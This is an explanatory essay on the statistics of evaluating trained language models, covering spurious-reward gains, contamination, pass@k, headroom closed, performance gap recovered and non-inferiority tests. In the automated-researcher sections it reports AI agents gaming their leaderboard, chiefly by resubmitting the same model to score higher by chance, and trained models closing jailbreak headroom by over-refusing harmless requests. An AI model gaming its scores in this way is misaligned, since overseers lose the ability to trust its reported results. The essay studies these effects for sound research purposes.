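Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It was right in 60.9% of answers with code and 28.0% of answers without. After training on random rewards, 95.6% of its answers contained code. If accuracy in each group had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, accounting for nearly half of the reported gain. Telling the untrained model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4%, almost exactly the starting score that Hochlehnert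 and colleagues measured. The same sentence lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo models tested, and random rewards generally didn't help those models either.

A meaningless reward can cause this shift because of how the training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), works. The model writes several answers to a question, and GRPO makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. With random rewards, these changes should cancel out on average. But GRPO also clips each update, which limits how much the probability of a token can change, and Shao and colleagues show that clipping favours what the model already tends to write. When they turned clipping off, average performance didn't improve, though some runs still did well by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a related account, in which clipped training on random rewards mainly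 changes how varied a model's outputs are.

Memorisation is a competing explanation for a gain over the starting model. Test questions in the pretraining data can help the finetuned model more than the starting model, even though both learned from that data. The starting model may have stored an answer but seldom produce it, and finetuning can make it produce the answer more often. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to such contamination.

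Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested for contamination in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* by giving models only the first 80% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gave the right final answer to 58.0% of the MATH-500 problems, but to none from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the model's release. A small Llama model scored 2.8% and 0%. The Qwen models had no consistent advantage on a factual test outside mathematics. This is good evidence that Qwen's training data included many of the MATH-500 problems, though AIME problems are also much harder, which may explain some of the difference.

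Shao and colleagues' results are also consistent with memorisation. On AIME 2025, most of the benefit of uninformative rewards disappeared, while rewards for correct answers kept a clear advantage. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers of the network that it links to memorised answers. But for these tests, it counts every question that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. This assumes much of what the study needs to prove, since a model can also start solving a question by switching to a better method.

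### Which gains survived a fair test?

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested many published models and their starting models with the same software and hardware. They tuned sampling settings for each model, used suitable prompts and averaged the results over ten runs on the small benchmarks and three on the larger ones. The table gives the gains, in points, for seven models trained with reinforcement learning.

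| Finetuned model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | R1-Distill-1.5B | +1.0 | +2.4 | −0.7 |
| STILL-3 | R1-Distill-1.5B | +6.0 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 | +2.9 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +2.0 | +2.0 | +12.6 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 | +12.2 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 | +15.1 |
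| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | +16.4 | +15.7 | +19.3 |

The small model R1-Distill-1.5B had already been trained on solutions from DeepSeek's much larger R1, and most further training improved it little. Qwen's pretrained models gained more. Even with their starting score corrected to 64.3%, reinforcement learning with real rewards added 12 to 15 points on MATH-500, so a gain can be real even when a badly tested starting model exaggerates it.

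LIMR and Oat-Zero improved on AIME 2024 but not on the 2025 questions, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting. Open Reasoner Zero and DeepScaleR improved on both years, so overfitting isn't inevitable. Supervised finetuning on reasoning written by stronger models also produced gains that carried over to the 2025 questions.

The AIME figures need some caution because each year's test has only 30 questions. One more correct answer adds 3.3 points, and scores from single runs varied by as much as 15 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues count STILL-3 among the models without a significant improvement, although its 6-point gain on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 times the standard error of the difference between two ten-run averages. That gain is the larger of two on AIME, and the other is under 2 points. Repeated runs measure how well a model does on these 30 questions, but another 30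 might give a different result.

Final scores can be wrong too. Tu and colleagues re-tested published finetuned models with the same sampling limits and answer checker. Open-RS3's developers had reported 46.7% on AIME 2024, but the model scored 30.9% in the new test. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.7% for its starting model, so the gain would be 18 points using the reported score but is only about 2 using the new one.

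Of the 14 scores that Tu and colleagues compared, the published figure was higher in eight and lower in six, so the errors didn't always make the models look better. On AIME 2024, however, the published figure was higher for six of seven models. The comparison shows that published final scores are often unreliable, but it covers only finetuned models, so it can't show how often researchers understated the starting scores.

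### Answering more questions

Accuracy can also rise because a model starts answering questions it used to decline. Suppose a starting model attempts 500 of 1,000 questions and gets 100 right. After training, it attempts all 1,000 and gets 100 of the original 500 and 50 of the others right. Its score rises from 10% to 15%, although its accuracy on the original 500 is still 20% and its wrong answers have risen from 400 to 850.

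Tu and colleagues found this pattern on factual questions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a related model trained with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. A version with supervised finetuning on reasoning left 76 unanswered, so the drop isn't specific to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1 also left fewer questions unanswered than the chat model V3 (81 compared with 480), but it was more accurate on the questions both attempted, at 34.6% compared with 27.5%. R1's stated confidence also matched its accuracy more closely than V3's did.

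A model should always guess on a mathematics test that gives no credit for declining to answer. But for someone who relies on the answers, 450 extra mistakes may easily outweigh 50 extra correct answers. Tu and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report the number of unanswered questions and the accuracy on questions that both models attempted.

### What if the starting model gets more attempts?

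Single-attempt accuracy measures how often a model succeeds on its first try. Researchers who want to know whether a model can solve a problem at all use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In practice, researchers usually draw a larger number of answers, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include a correct one:

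pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct answers out of ten, pass@5 is about 78%.

A model can have better single-attempt accuracy than its starting model but a lower pass@k. Suppose the starting model has a 30% chance of solving each of 80 problems and no chance on another 20. After training, the model has a 90% chance on 60 of the 100 problems and no chance on the other 40.

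| Attempts (k) | Starting model | Finetuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0% | 54.0% |
| 2 | 40.8% | 59.4% |
| 4 | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| 16 | 79.7% | 60.0% |

In the table, the finetuned model leads by 30 points when each model gets one attempt and trails by almost 20 when each gets sixteen. Unequal numbers of attempts distort the comparison. If the finetuned model got four attempts and the starting model got one, the gain would appear to be 36 points, even though there is no gain when both get four. Tu and colleagues write that papers often give the finetuned model more attempts.

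Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same crossover in real models. They compared finetuned models from several families with their starting models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They gave both models in each pair the same prompt, temperature and token limit. The finetuned model scored higher with only a few attempts, but the starting model overtook it as the number of attempts increased. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts.

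Yue and colleagues left out few-shot examples to keep the comparison equal. The omission could only have made the test harder for the starting models, so it strengthens the result.

With many attempts, a model might reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand on the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. Each model had solved 25 of these. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25, and the finetuned model for 23. Programming tests are even harder to pass by luck, and the starting model overtook the finetuned one on those too. The hand check covered few problems, but lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result.

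Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without giving it new reasoning abilities. This still saves attempts. In the example above, the starting model needs between six and seven attempts to match the 90% success rate that the finetuned model has with one. It also needs some way to pick out the correct answer, which pass@k assumes is always possible. Programmers with good tests can identify correct answers almost that reliably, but most people asking a model for advice can't.

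Other results are more mixed. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model on AIME 2024 shrank from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.2 with ten, which fits Yue and colleagues' account. They saw no consistent loss across models and benchmarks, but they tested only up to ten attempts, and the crossover often came after more than ten. The lead of s1.1-7B, which had supervised finetuning on another model's reasoning, grew from 5.7 points to 13.5. This also fits Yue and colleagues' finding that learning from a stronger model can expand the range of problems a model solves.

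Tu and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning can sometimes do this as well. Using much longer training with periodic resets, the ProRL paper reports solutions that sampling from the starting model didn't reach, with the largest gains where the starting model was weakest. Another group rewarded correct but improbable solutions and improved its model's multi-attempt results at proving theorems. So Yue and colleagues' findings accurately describe the models they tested but don't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

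Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, use pass@k to explain when the surprising results appear. Methods such as training with inaccurate rewards or on a single example worked mostly when the starting model already had a high pass@k on the task. On harder tasks, these methods taught the models little, but ordinary reinforcement learning still worked. Researchers can therefore measure the starting model's pass@k before training to help predict whether a gain could come from elicitation alone.

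### Better controls

The most direct remedy is to put equal effort into getting the best performance from each model, which may mean giving them different prompts. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing temperature and related settings separately for each model, then keeping them fixed across benchmarks. Researchers could extend this approach to prompts by trying the same number on each model and comparing the best results.

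Evaluators should choose settings such as the prompt using different questions from the ones they report results on. Suppose five prompts are equally good, a model's true accuracy is 60%, and the errors in the five measured scores are independent. On 500 questions, the highest-scoring prompt would appear about 2.5 points better than it is. If evaluators searched for a good prompt for only one of the models, they would bias the measured gain by about that much, even if no prompt helped.

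A simpler check is to test both models under both the training setup and the best setup found for the starting model. If the gain is 20 points under the training setup and 6 under the other, most of the 20-point gain came from fitting the model to the training prompt. If the first *Spurious Rewards* experiment had included these four scores, much of the dispute would have been unnecessary.

The untrained control should include few-shot prompting, because it takes few resources and doesn't change the model. Chandak and colleagues concede that comparing a few-shot starting model with a finetuned model given no examples isn't entirely fair, but they argue that training claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt. That is a sensible minimum for a practical claim, but to measure what training changed, researchers should also test the finetuned model with the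 same examples.

Both models also need the same number of attempts at each problem. Tu and colleagues ask for a curve of accuracy against the number of attempts, k, along with at least three runs with different random seeds and at least one benchmark that shows no sign of contamination. The curve takes more computing than a single score, but it shows whether training improved only the first attempt or also the chance of solving a problem within many attempts.

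In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the test questions themselves as an upper control. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 68.8% on the MATH benchmark before training, and 74.0% after training on either the test questions or the ordinary training set. A model trained on the test should normally have a large advantage. When it has none, a good score on unseen questions from that benchmark is weak evidence of how well the training would generalise to different kinds of questions.

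Sham training, the opposite control, keeps the same prompts and number of steps but replaces the reward with an uninformative one, like a placebo in a medical trial. The difference between the real and sham runs estimates how much the information in the reward contributed. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, that difference is 7.7 points (78.5 − 70.8). This calculation doesn't use the starting score, so the dispute over whether that score is 49% or 64% doesn't affect it.

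The kind of sham should match the question. A random reward controls for everything the training procedure does regardless of the answers. A format reward also controls for learning to put the answer in a box, and correct rewards scored 15.3 points higher than that sham. Oddly, the random reward did better than the format reward, a reminder that one sham run is not a precise baseline. Neither difference measures the whole benefit of training, since users also benefit from whatever the sham run improves, unless they could get the same improvement from a prompt.

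Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to test training algorithms, again with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When every answer has the same expected reward, there is nothing to learn, so performance should stay flat on average. It stayed flat with RLoo and REBEL, which improved the model only when the rewards were real. With GRPO, performance rose considerably on one random seed and fell on another. Shao and colleagues, by contrast, found consistent gains from GRPO across several seeds. A study that uses GRPO therefore needs several sham runs and several real ones, because a difference between a single sham run and a single real run could come mostly from the seeds.

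## What do "headroom closed" and "capability retained" hide?

A six-point gain can be large on one benchmark and small on another, because a model that starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points, while one that starts at 20% can gain up to 80. If researchers average raw gains over several benchmarks, the ones with low starting scores can dominate the average. Some evaluations don't use percentages, such as audits that grade behaviour from 1 to 10. Headroom closed puts these gains on one scale by dividing each by the largest gain possible.

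When the score is the share of questions answered correctly, headroom closed is the net share of the starting model's errors that training removed. Two rounds of training that each halve the errors therefore close the same share of headroom, whereas win rates make the second round look less productive.

The costs show up when the starting scores are far apart.

| Change in accuracy | Headroom closed | Capability retained | Errors left |
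|---|---|---|---|
| 90% → 95% | 50% | 106% | 5% |
| 20% → 60% | 50% | 300% | 40% |
| 95% → 90% | −100% | 95% | 10% |
| 20% → 15% | −6% | 75% | 85% |

The first two models both closed half of their headroom, but one now gets 5% of questions wrong and the other 40%. Someone deciding whether to rely on either model needs the figures in the last column.

Capability retained makes losses near the ceiling look small. A model that falls from 95% to 90% keeps about 95% of its original score but makes twice as many errors. Headroom closed makes such losses look large. A gain can never exceed 100%, but a fall from 95% to 85% counts as −200%, enough to cancel gains of 50% on four other benchmarks in a simple average.

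### Noise near the ceiling

Dividing by a small headroom also magnifies measurement error. Suppose training changes nothing, so both models have a true accuracy of s₀, and researchers estimate each score from n questions with independent errors. The standard error of the difference is √(2s₀(1 − s₀)/n). Dividing by the headroom, 1 − s₀, gives

standard error of headroom closed ≈ √(2s₀ / (n(1 − s₀))).

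With 400 questions, the results are as follows.

| Starting score | Standard error in points | As a share of headroom |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8 | 4% |
| 60% | 3.5 | 9% |
| 90% | 2.1 | 21% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 31% |

At a starting score of 95%, the standard error is smallest in points but largest as a share of headroom. The model would have to close about 60% of its headroom for the gain to exceed what chance usually produces. Reducing the standard error to 5% of the headroom would take about 15,200 questions.

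Both models usually answer the same questions, so researchers can get a smaller standard error by analysing only the answers that changed. If 12 of the 400 answers changed, half of them for the better, the standard error would be √12/400, or 0.87 points, which is still 17% of the headroom.

### Guessing

A model that has forgotten everything still scores about 25% on a four-choice test. If it started at 70%, it has "retained" 36% of its capability.

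Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among the k choices. If its accuracy is a, the share of answers it knows is

(k·a − 1) / (k − 1).

A model with 70% accuracy on a four-choice test knows 60% of the answers and guesses a quarter of the rest correctly. At 55% accuracy, it knows 40%. A model that falls from 70% to 55% therefore retains 79% of its raw score but only 67% of its score above chance. This correction for guessing is rough, because a model that can rule out one wrong choice will guess correctly a third of the time.

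Headroom closed doesn't need to be corrected for guessing, because the correction multiplies the gain and the headroom by the same factor. A rise from 55% to 70% closes 15 of 45 points before the correction and 20 of 60 after it, which is a third either way.

Neither percentage shows which answers changed. Harmon and colleagues therefore count the questions that a model got right before training and wrong afterwards, and those that went from wrong to right. They then subtract the changes that guessing alone would produce. If the model in the example above forgot 20% of the answers, learned none and guessed independently each time, 22.5% of its answers would change from right to wrong and 7.5% from wrong to right. The correction subtracts 4.5 points from each, leaving 18% forgotten and 3% learned, which is close to the true 20% and 0%.

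Harmon and colleagues applied the method to nearly 30 combinations of model and training. Instruction tuning brought substantial gains in mathematics, while forgetting was highest on questions about culture and general knowledge. Overall capability retained could still be 100% if the gains offset the losses.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) made "headroom closed" the target of an automated search. Teams of five AI agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that would make small open models behave better, and each team worked on one alignment failure. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

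| Failure | Behaviour the tests penalise | Model trained |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request in a disguised form | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | Stating what it knows to be false under pressure | Gemma-2-2B |
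| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Letting demographic group shape its writing | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's real goal | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Olmo-3-7B |

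For each failure, the researchers scored methods on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, they calculated the fraction of headroom closed, taking 1 as the best possible score. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies m numbers and takes the m-th root, and disqualified methods that clearly damaged general capability. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

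These percentages don't show that reward hacking is easier to fix than sycophancy, because the benchmarks differ and the models generally do too. For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose the model with the most room to improve. They also required every starting score to be between 0.05 and 0.9. The upper limit avoids the worst of the noise near the ceiling, but with 200 questions, about the average for these benchmarks, a starting score of 0.9 would still give a standard error of 30% of the headroom.

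The geometric mean favours methods that help on every benchmark. If a method closes 90%, 60% and 0% of the headroom on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 50%, but the geometric mean is zero because one factor is zero. This makes it harder to get a high score by overfitting one test.

The rule also makes the score very sensitive to small changes when the gain on one benchmark is near zero. Suppose the third benchmark has 200 questions and the untrained model answers half of them correctly. A method that gets one more right closes 1% of the headroom, and the geometric mean jumps from zero to 18%. If it gets seven more right than the untrained model, which is about one standard error, the mean rises to 34%. The search can therefore favor a method because it was lucky on the benchmark where it improved least.

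A geometric mean can also hide very uneven results. The best sycophancy method had a geometric mean of 26.4% across three benchmarks. It closed 67.7% of the headroom on a test of feedback to users and 33.3% on a test of personal moral disputes, which implies that it closed only about 8% on the third.

In a separate experiment with two larger models, Chen and colleagues scored ten kinds of harm at once. The untrained models were already close to the safest score on most of them, so it was easy for one to show no improvement and reduce the whole score to zero. They replaced the formula with

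(number of harms improved / 10) × (geometric mean over the improved harms).

This solves one problem but can give a safer model a lower score. If nine harms improve by 20% and the tenth doesn't change, the score is 18%. If the tenth improves by 1% instead, the score falls to 15%. The tenth has to improve by about 7% before the score is back to 18%.

### The best of 150 attempts

The winning method for each failure was the best of roughly 150, and Chen and colleagues warn that its score is biased upward. When many noisy scores are compared, the highest is usually partly due to luck.

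How large the bias is depends on how much the methods really differ. Suppose each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4 points of headroom. If all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would be about 2.65 standard deviations too high, or nearly 11 points. If the methods' true scores also varied normally, with a standard deviation of 12 points, the winner's score would be too high by about

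2.65 × 4² / √(4² + 12²) ≈ 3 points.

The agents apparently understood this. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard.

Averaging over several search runs doesn't remove the bias, because each run's figure is the maximum of many scores. On deception, Anthropic reports that one run closed 82% of the gap and that several runs closed 85% on average. It compares the 85% with 20% for human researchers, which is the average of proposals from six people. It also says that the best automated method did 20% better than the best human proposal. That would mean the best human proposal closed roughly 62% to 71% of the gap, depending on whether the 20% is in percentage points or relative terms and which automated score it refers to.

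The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to revise it after seeing a score. The agents could see the result on each benchmark and work on the weakest. This difference matters a great deal because the score is a geometric mean, so a human idea that helped on all but one benchmark scored zero. On three of the seven failures that people worked on, no human idea passed the capability check with a score above zero. Chen and colleagues rightly say that this isn't a direct comparison.

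Tests that played no part in selecting the winning methods are a better check on them. For each failure, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on that benchmark in all ten cases. They also ran Petri, an automated audit that uses one language model to try to provoke misbehavior in another. A judge grades each conversation from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer. For this audit, the researchers chose the leading method with the best hidden-benchmark score, so Petri was still an independent test but the hidden benchmark no longer was. The chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length, and the improvements carried over to larger models. This is good evidence that the methods work, though it doesn't confirm the size of the percentages.

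The search score only partly predicted the Petri results. On deception, the untrained model's Petri grade was 7.5. A method near the bottom of the leaderboard had closed a little headroom on the benchmarks but did worse than the untrained model on Petri, at 8.1. A method from the middle scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference well within the noise. On prompt injection, the middle method improved the grade by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. The researchers audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they leave open whether the benefit levels off.

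Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When a team optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others. In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, a model could close headroom by refusing more requests. On one benchmark, methods that the researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the headroom, while the methods they accepted closed 28.6%.

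### A second reference point

A perfect score may be impossible to reach. If 5% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model that is always right scores 95%. A rise from 85% to 90% then closes a third of the gap to 100%, but half of the gap to the highest attainable score. For an audit of behaviour, nobody knows what the highest attainable score is.

The result is easier to interpret when compared with another trained model's. In their last experiment, Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

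Alone, 65% could be disappointing or excellent. The second figure shows that it is about 90% of what the production training achieved on the same audit. But the model the agents trained still has 35% of the gap left, compared with 28% for the released model, so its remaining shortfall is 25% larger. Both descriptions are correct, and readers will see the result differently depending on which one the developer chooses.

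Neither percentage shows how badly the early checkpoint behaved. The seven-point difference between the two models is 0.07 of a grade if the checkpoint averaged 2 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and about half a grade if it averaged 8. The comparison is also limited because the agents optimised for this audit and these ten failures, while production training has other aims too, and because the 65% is again the best of many attempts.

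### Performance gap recovered

Some researchers build the second reference point into the score. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They studied an analogy, in which a weak model supervises a strong one. They finetuned a small model on correct labels, used its predictions to label new examples, and finetuned a larger model on those imperfect labels. They also finetuned the larger model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

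PGR = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model).

If these three scores are 70%, 60% and 80%, the PGR is 50%. When GPT-4 was trained with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered around half of the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when training included a term that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own predictions. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still uses this formula.

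PGR has a more realistic upper limit than headroom closed, but its zero is the weak teacher's score, not the strong model's starting score. If the strong model in the example could already score 72% with a good prompt, finetuning on weak labels made it worse, even though the PGR is still 50%. A study therefore also needs to test the strong model before finetuning.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, the predecessor of the study on ten alignment failures, did include such a test, with a carefully optimised prompt. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat preferences. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. But the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so Wen and colleagues concede that their test set was in effect a validation set. In an extreme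 case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next generation.

Results on other tasks are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, while the second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. Another of the agents' methods had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data but improved Claude Sonnet 4 by only half a point in Anthropic's production setup, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they didn't bring out the larger model's knowledge well enough.

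They had also chosen two small models with a substantial gap between them, which matters because PGR becomes unstable when the gap is small. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009, which converts to a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. Dividing by the gap of about 21 points made the error nearly five times as large. With a gap of 2 points, the same error in accuracy would become an error of ±0.45 in PGR.

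If the weak model beats the supposed ceiling, the denominator is negative and better students get lower scores. Suppose the weak model scores 80% and the strong model trained on correct labels scores 79%. A student that scores 81% then has a PGR of −100%, and one that scores 78% has a PGR of 200%. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) calls the metric invalid in such cases and leaves those cells of its results table blank.

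A student can recover the whole performance gap and still have low accuracy. In the same table, one strong model trained on correct labels solved only 7.4% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A student that matched it would have a PGR of 100% but get more than nine problems in ten wrong. Researchers can keep readers from mistaking full recovery for high accuracy by printing the three accuracies next to the ratio.

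## When does "no significant drop" show that ability was preserved?

Researchers who train a model to be safer often report that its test scores showed no statistically significant drop. Readers tend to conclude that the model kept its abilities, but even a large drop may not be significant on a small test. Suppose a model answers 16 of 20 questions correctly before training and 12 afterwards, having lost five correct answers and gained one. Its accuracy has fallen from 80% to 60%. If losses and gains were equally likely, at least five of the six changes would be losses about 11% of the time, so the drop is not significant by the usual 5% standard.

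*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) distinguishes detection, which looks for evidence that a model changed, from certification, which looks for evidence that any change was smaller than a stated size. Reports of "no significant drop" confuse the two. Singh studies compression, which stores a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run, but the distinction applies equally to finetuning.

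### Ruling out a loss

An ordinary significance test assumes that training changed nothing and asks whether the data contradict this. A non-inferiority test assumes that training caused a loss of at least m points, where m is a margin that the researchers fix in advance. Ability counts as preserved only if the data contradict that assumption, which they do when

observed change − 1.645 × standard error > −m.

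The left side is the lower end of a 90% confidence interval. With the factor of 1.645, a model that really lost m points has only a 5% chance of passing. An equivalence test also rules out large gains in the same way. After safety training, a gain in ability is rarely a problem, so the check for losses is usually enough.

Using fewer questions increases the standard error, which makes a "no significant drop" check easier to pass and a non-inferiority test harder to pass. A researcher who wants to report preserved ability therefore has a reason to use few questions when checking for a significant drop and many when testing for non-inferiority.

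A small test can miss a large drop in ability. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares a method for unlearning, which trains a model to forget chosen information, with and without an added component. It describes capability as "preserved" because every difference is within 1.2 standard errors. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the score fell from 45.1% to 41.5%. The reported standard error implies a 95% interval from a 14-point loss to a 7-point gain. The added component may well be harmless, but this test is too small to show that.

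Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results, because afterwards they can always find one that the model passes. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on the internal activations of language models that use software tools, compared five differences with a margin of ±7 points suggested by a reviewer. All five intervals fell inside it. The paper rightly labels this result exploratory, because the margin was set after the main results.

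Stated margins seem to be rare. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none with a margin stated in advance. Roitman's 2% limit on benchmark drops could serve as a margin once its units are specified.

### The check in the automated-researcher study

Chen and colleagues used AI agents to search for training methods to mitigate ten alignment failures, and they needed a check they could repeat for every method. They used 300 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, 200 problems from GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a response follows explicit instructions. They disqualified a method only if the trained model's 95% interval on one of these benchmarks lay entirely below the untrained model's.

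How large a drop this rule allows depends on the number of questions. If the untrained model scores 80% on a test of 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 points, so the interval extends about 3.5 points either way. The trained model's interval is about as wide, so the two stop overlapping only when the observed drop exceeds about 7 points. With 200 questions, the drop has to exceed about 12 points.

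This standard is more lenient than ordinary significance. On 500 questions, a drop of 5 points would be significant at the 5% level even if we treated the two scores as independent. Because the limit applies to the observed drop, some models with large true losses will pass by luck. On 200 questions, if a fifth of the answers changed, a model with a true loss of 8 points would pass about nine times in ten.

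The reported methods did reduce ability. MMLU scores stayed flat or rose on eight of the ten failures. GSM8K scores did so on seven, but fell by 10 points for reward hacking and 5 for social bias. IFEval scores fell on all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them: prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violation and hallucination. That would be very unlikely by chance, although the runs weren't fully independent, since they used the same prompts and some shared an untrained model.

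Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points pass, and that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". Their abstract more generously describes the methods as "largely preserving general capability", which is hard to defend for instruction-following. A 9.5-point drop is a net loss of 19 prompts out of 200. In a test comparing the two models prompt by prompt, that drop would be significant unless more than about 80 of the 200 prompts had changed between pass and fail.

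A pass-or-fail check also affects which methods a search finds. The agents' score measured only safety, so a method that closed slightly more headroom than another ranked above it, even if it lost 11 points on IFEval and the other lost none. The agents therefore had no reason to avoid losses that would pass the check.

### Counting the answers that changed

Comparing the two models question by question gives a more precise result. Suppose training turns 40 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right on a test of 500 questions. The score falls by 2 percentage points, but 14% of the answers changed between right and wrong.

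Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, give the variance for this paired comparison. Each question contributes −1 if training lost it, +1 if training gained it and 0 otherwise. If a share L of the questions was lost and a share G gained, the standard error of the net change is

√((L + G − (G − L)²) / n).

If a model's score falls from 80% to 78% on the same n = 500 questions, with L = 8% of answers going from right to wrong and G = 6% from wrong to right, the standard error of the change is 1.67 points. The 95% interval is −2 ± 3.3, or −5.3 to +1.3, so the test can't exclude a loss of 3 points. If we treated the two scores as coming from separate tests, the interval would be ±5.0.

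The table keeps the same shares of lost and gained answers and changes only the length of the test.

| Questions | Lost | Gained | 95% interval for the change | Significant drop? | Passes a 3-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 6 | −9.3 to +5.3 | No | No |
| 500 | 40 | 30 | −5.3 to +1.3 | No | No |
| 2,000 | 160 | 120 | −3.6 to −0.4 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 800 | 600 | −2.7 to −1.3 | Yes | Yes |

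The observed loss is 2 points in every row. With 500 questions, the test was too short to show whether the model lost ability. With 10,000, the test shows a loss, but a smaller one than the researchers said they would accept. A drop can therefore be statistically significant even when ability was preserved, if "preserved" means that the loss stayed within that accepted margin.

Inconclusive results like the one with 500 questions are common. Singh drew 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals from public records. With a margin of 2 points, 69% of the comparisons in an older collection and 78% in a newer one showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence.

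Pairing can also change whether a drop counts as significant. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) tested four Gemma models before and after an intervention, using 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. The smallest model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 80.8% to 77.4%. The paper reports no measurable shift, with an interval of −8.4 to +1.6 percentage points. It also warns that precision was limited and that paired intervals would be narrower. If 14% of the answers changed, the paired interval would be −6.7 to −0.1, which excludes zero. One such result among twelve comparisons could still be due to chance.

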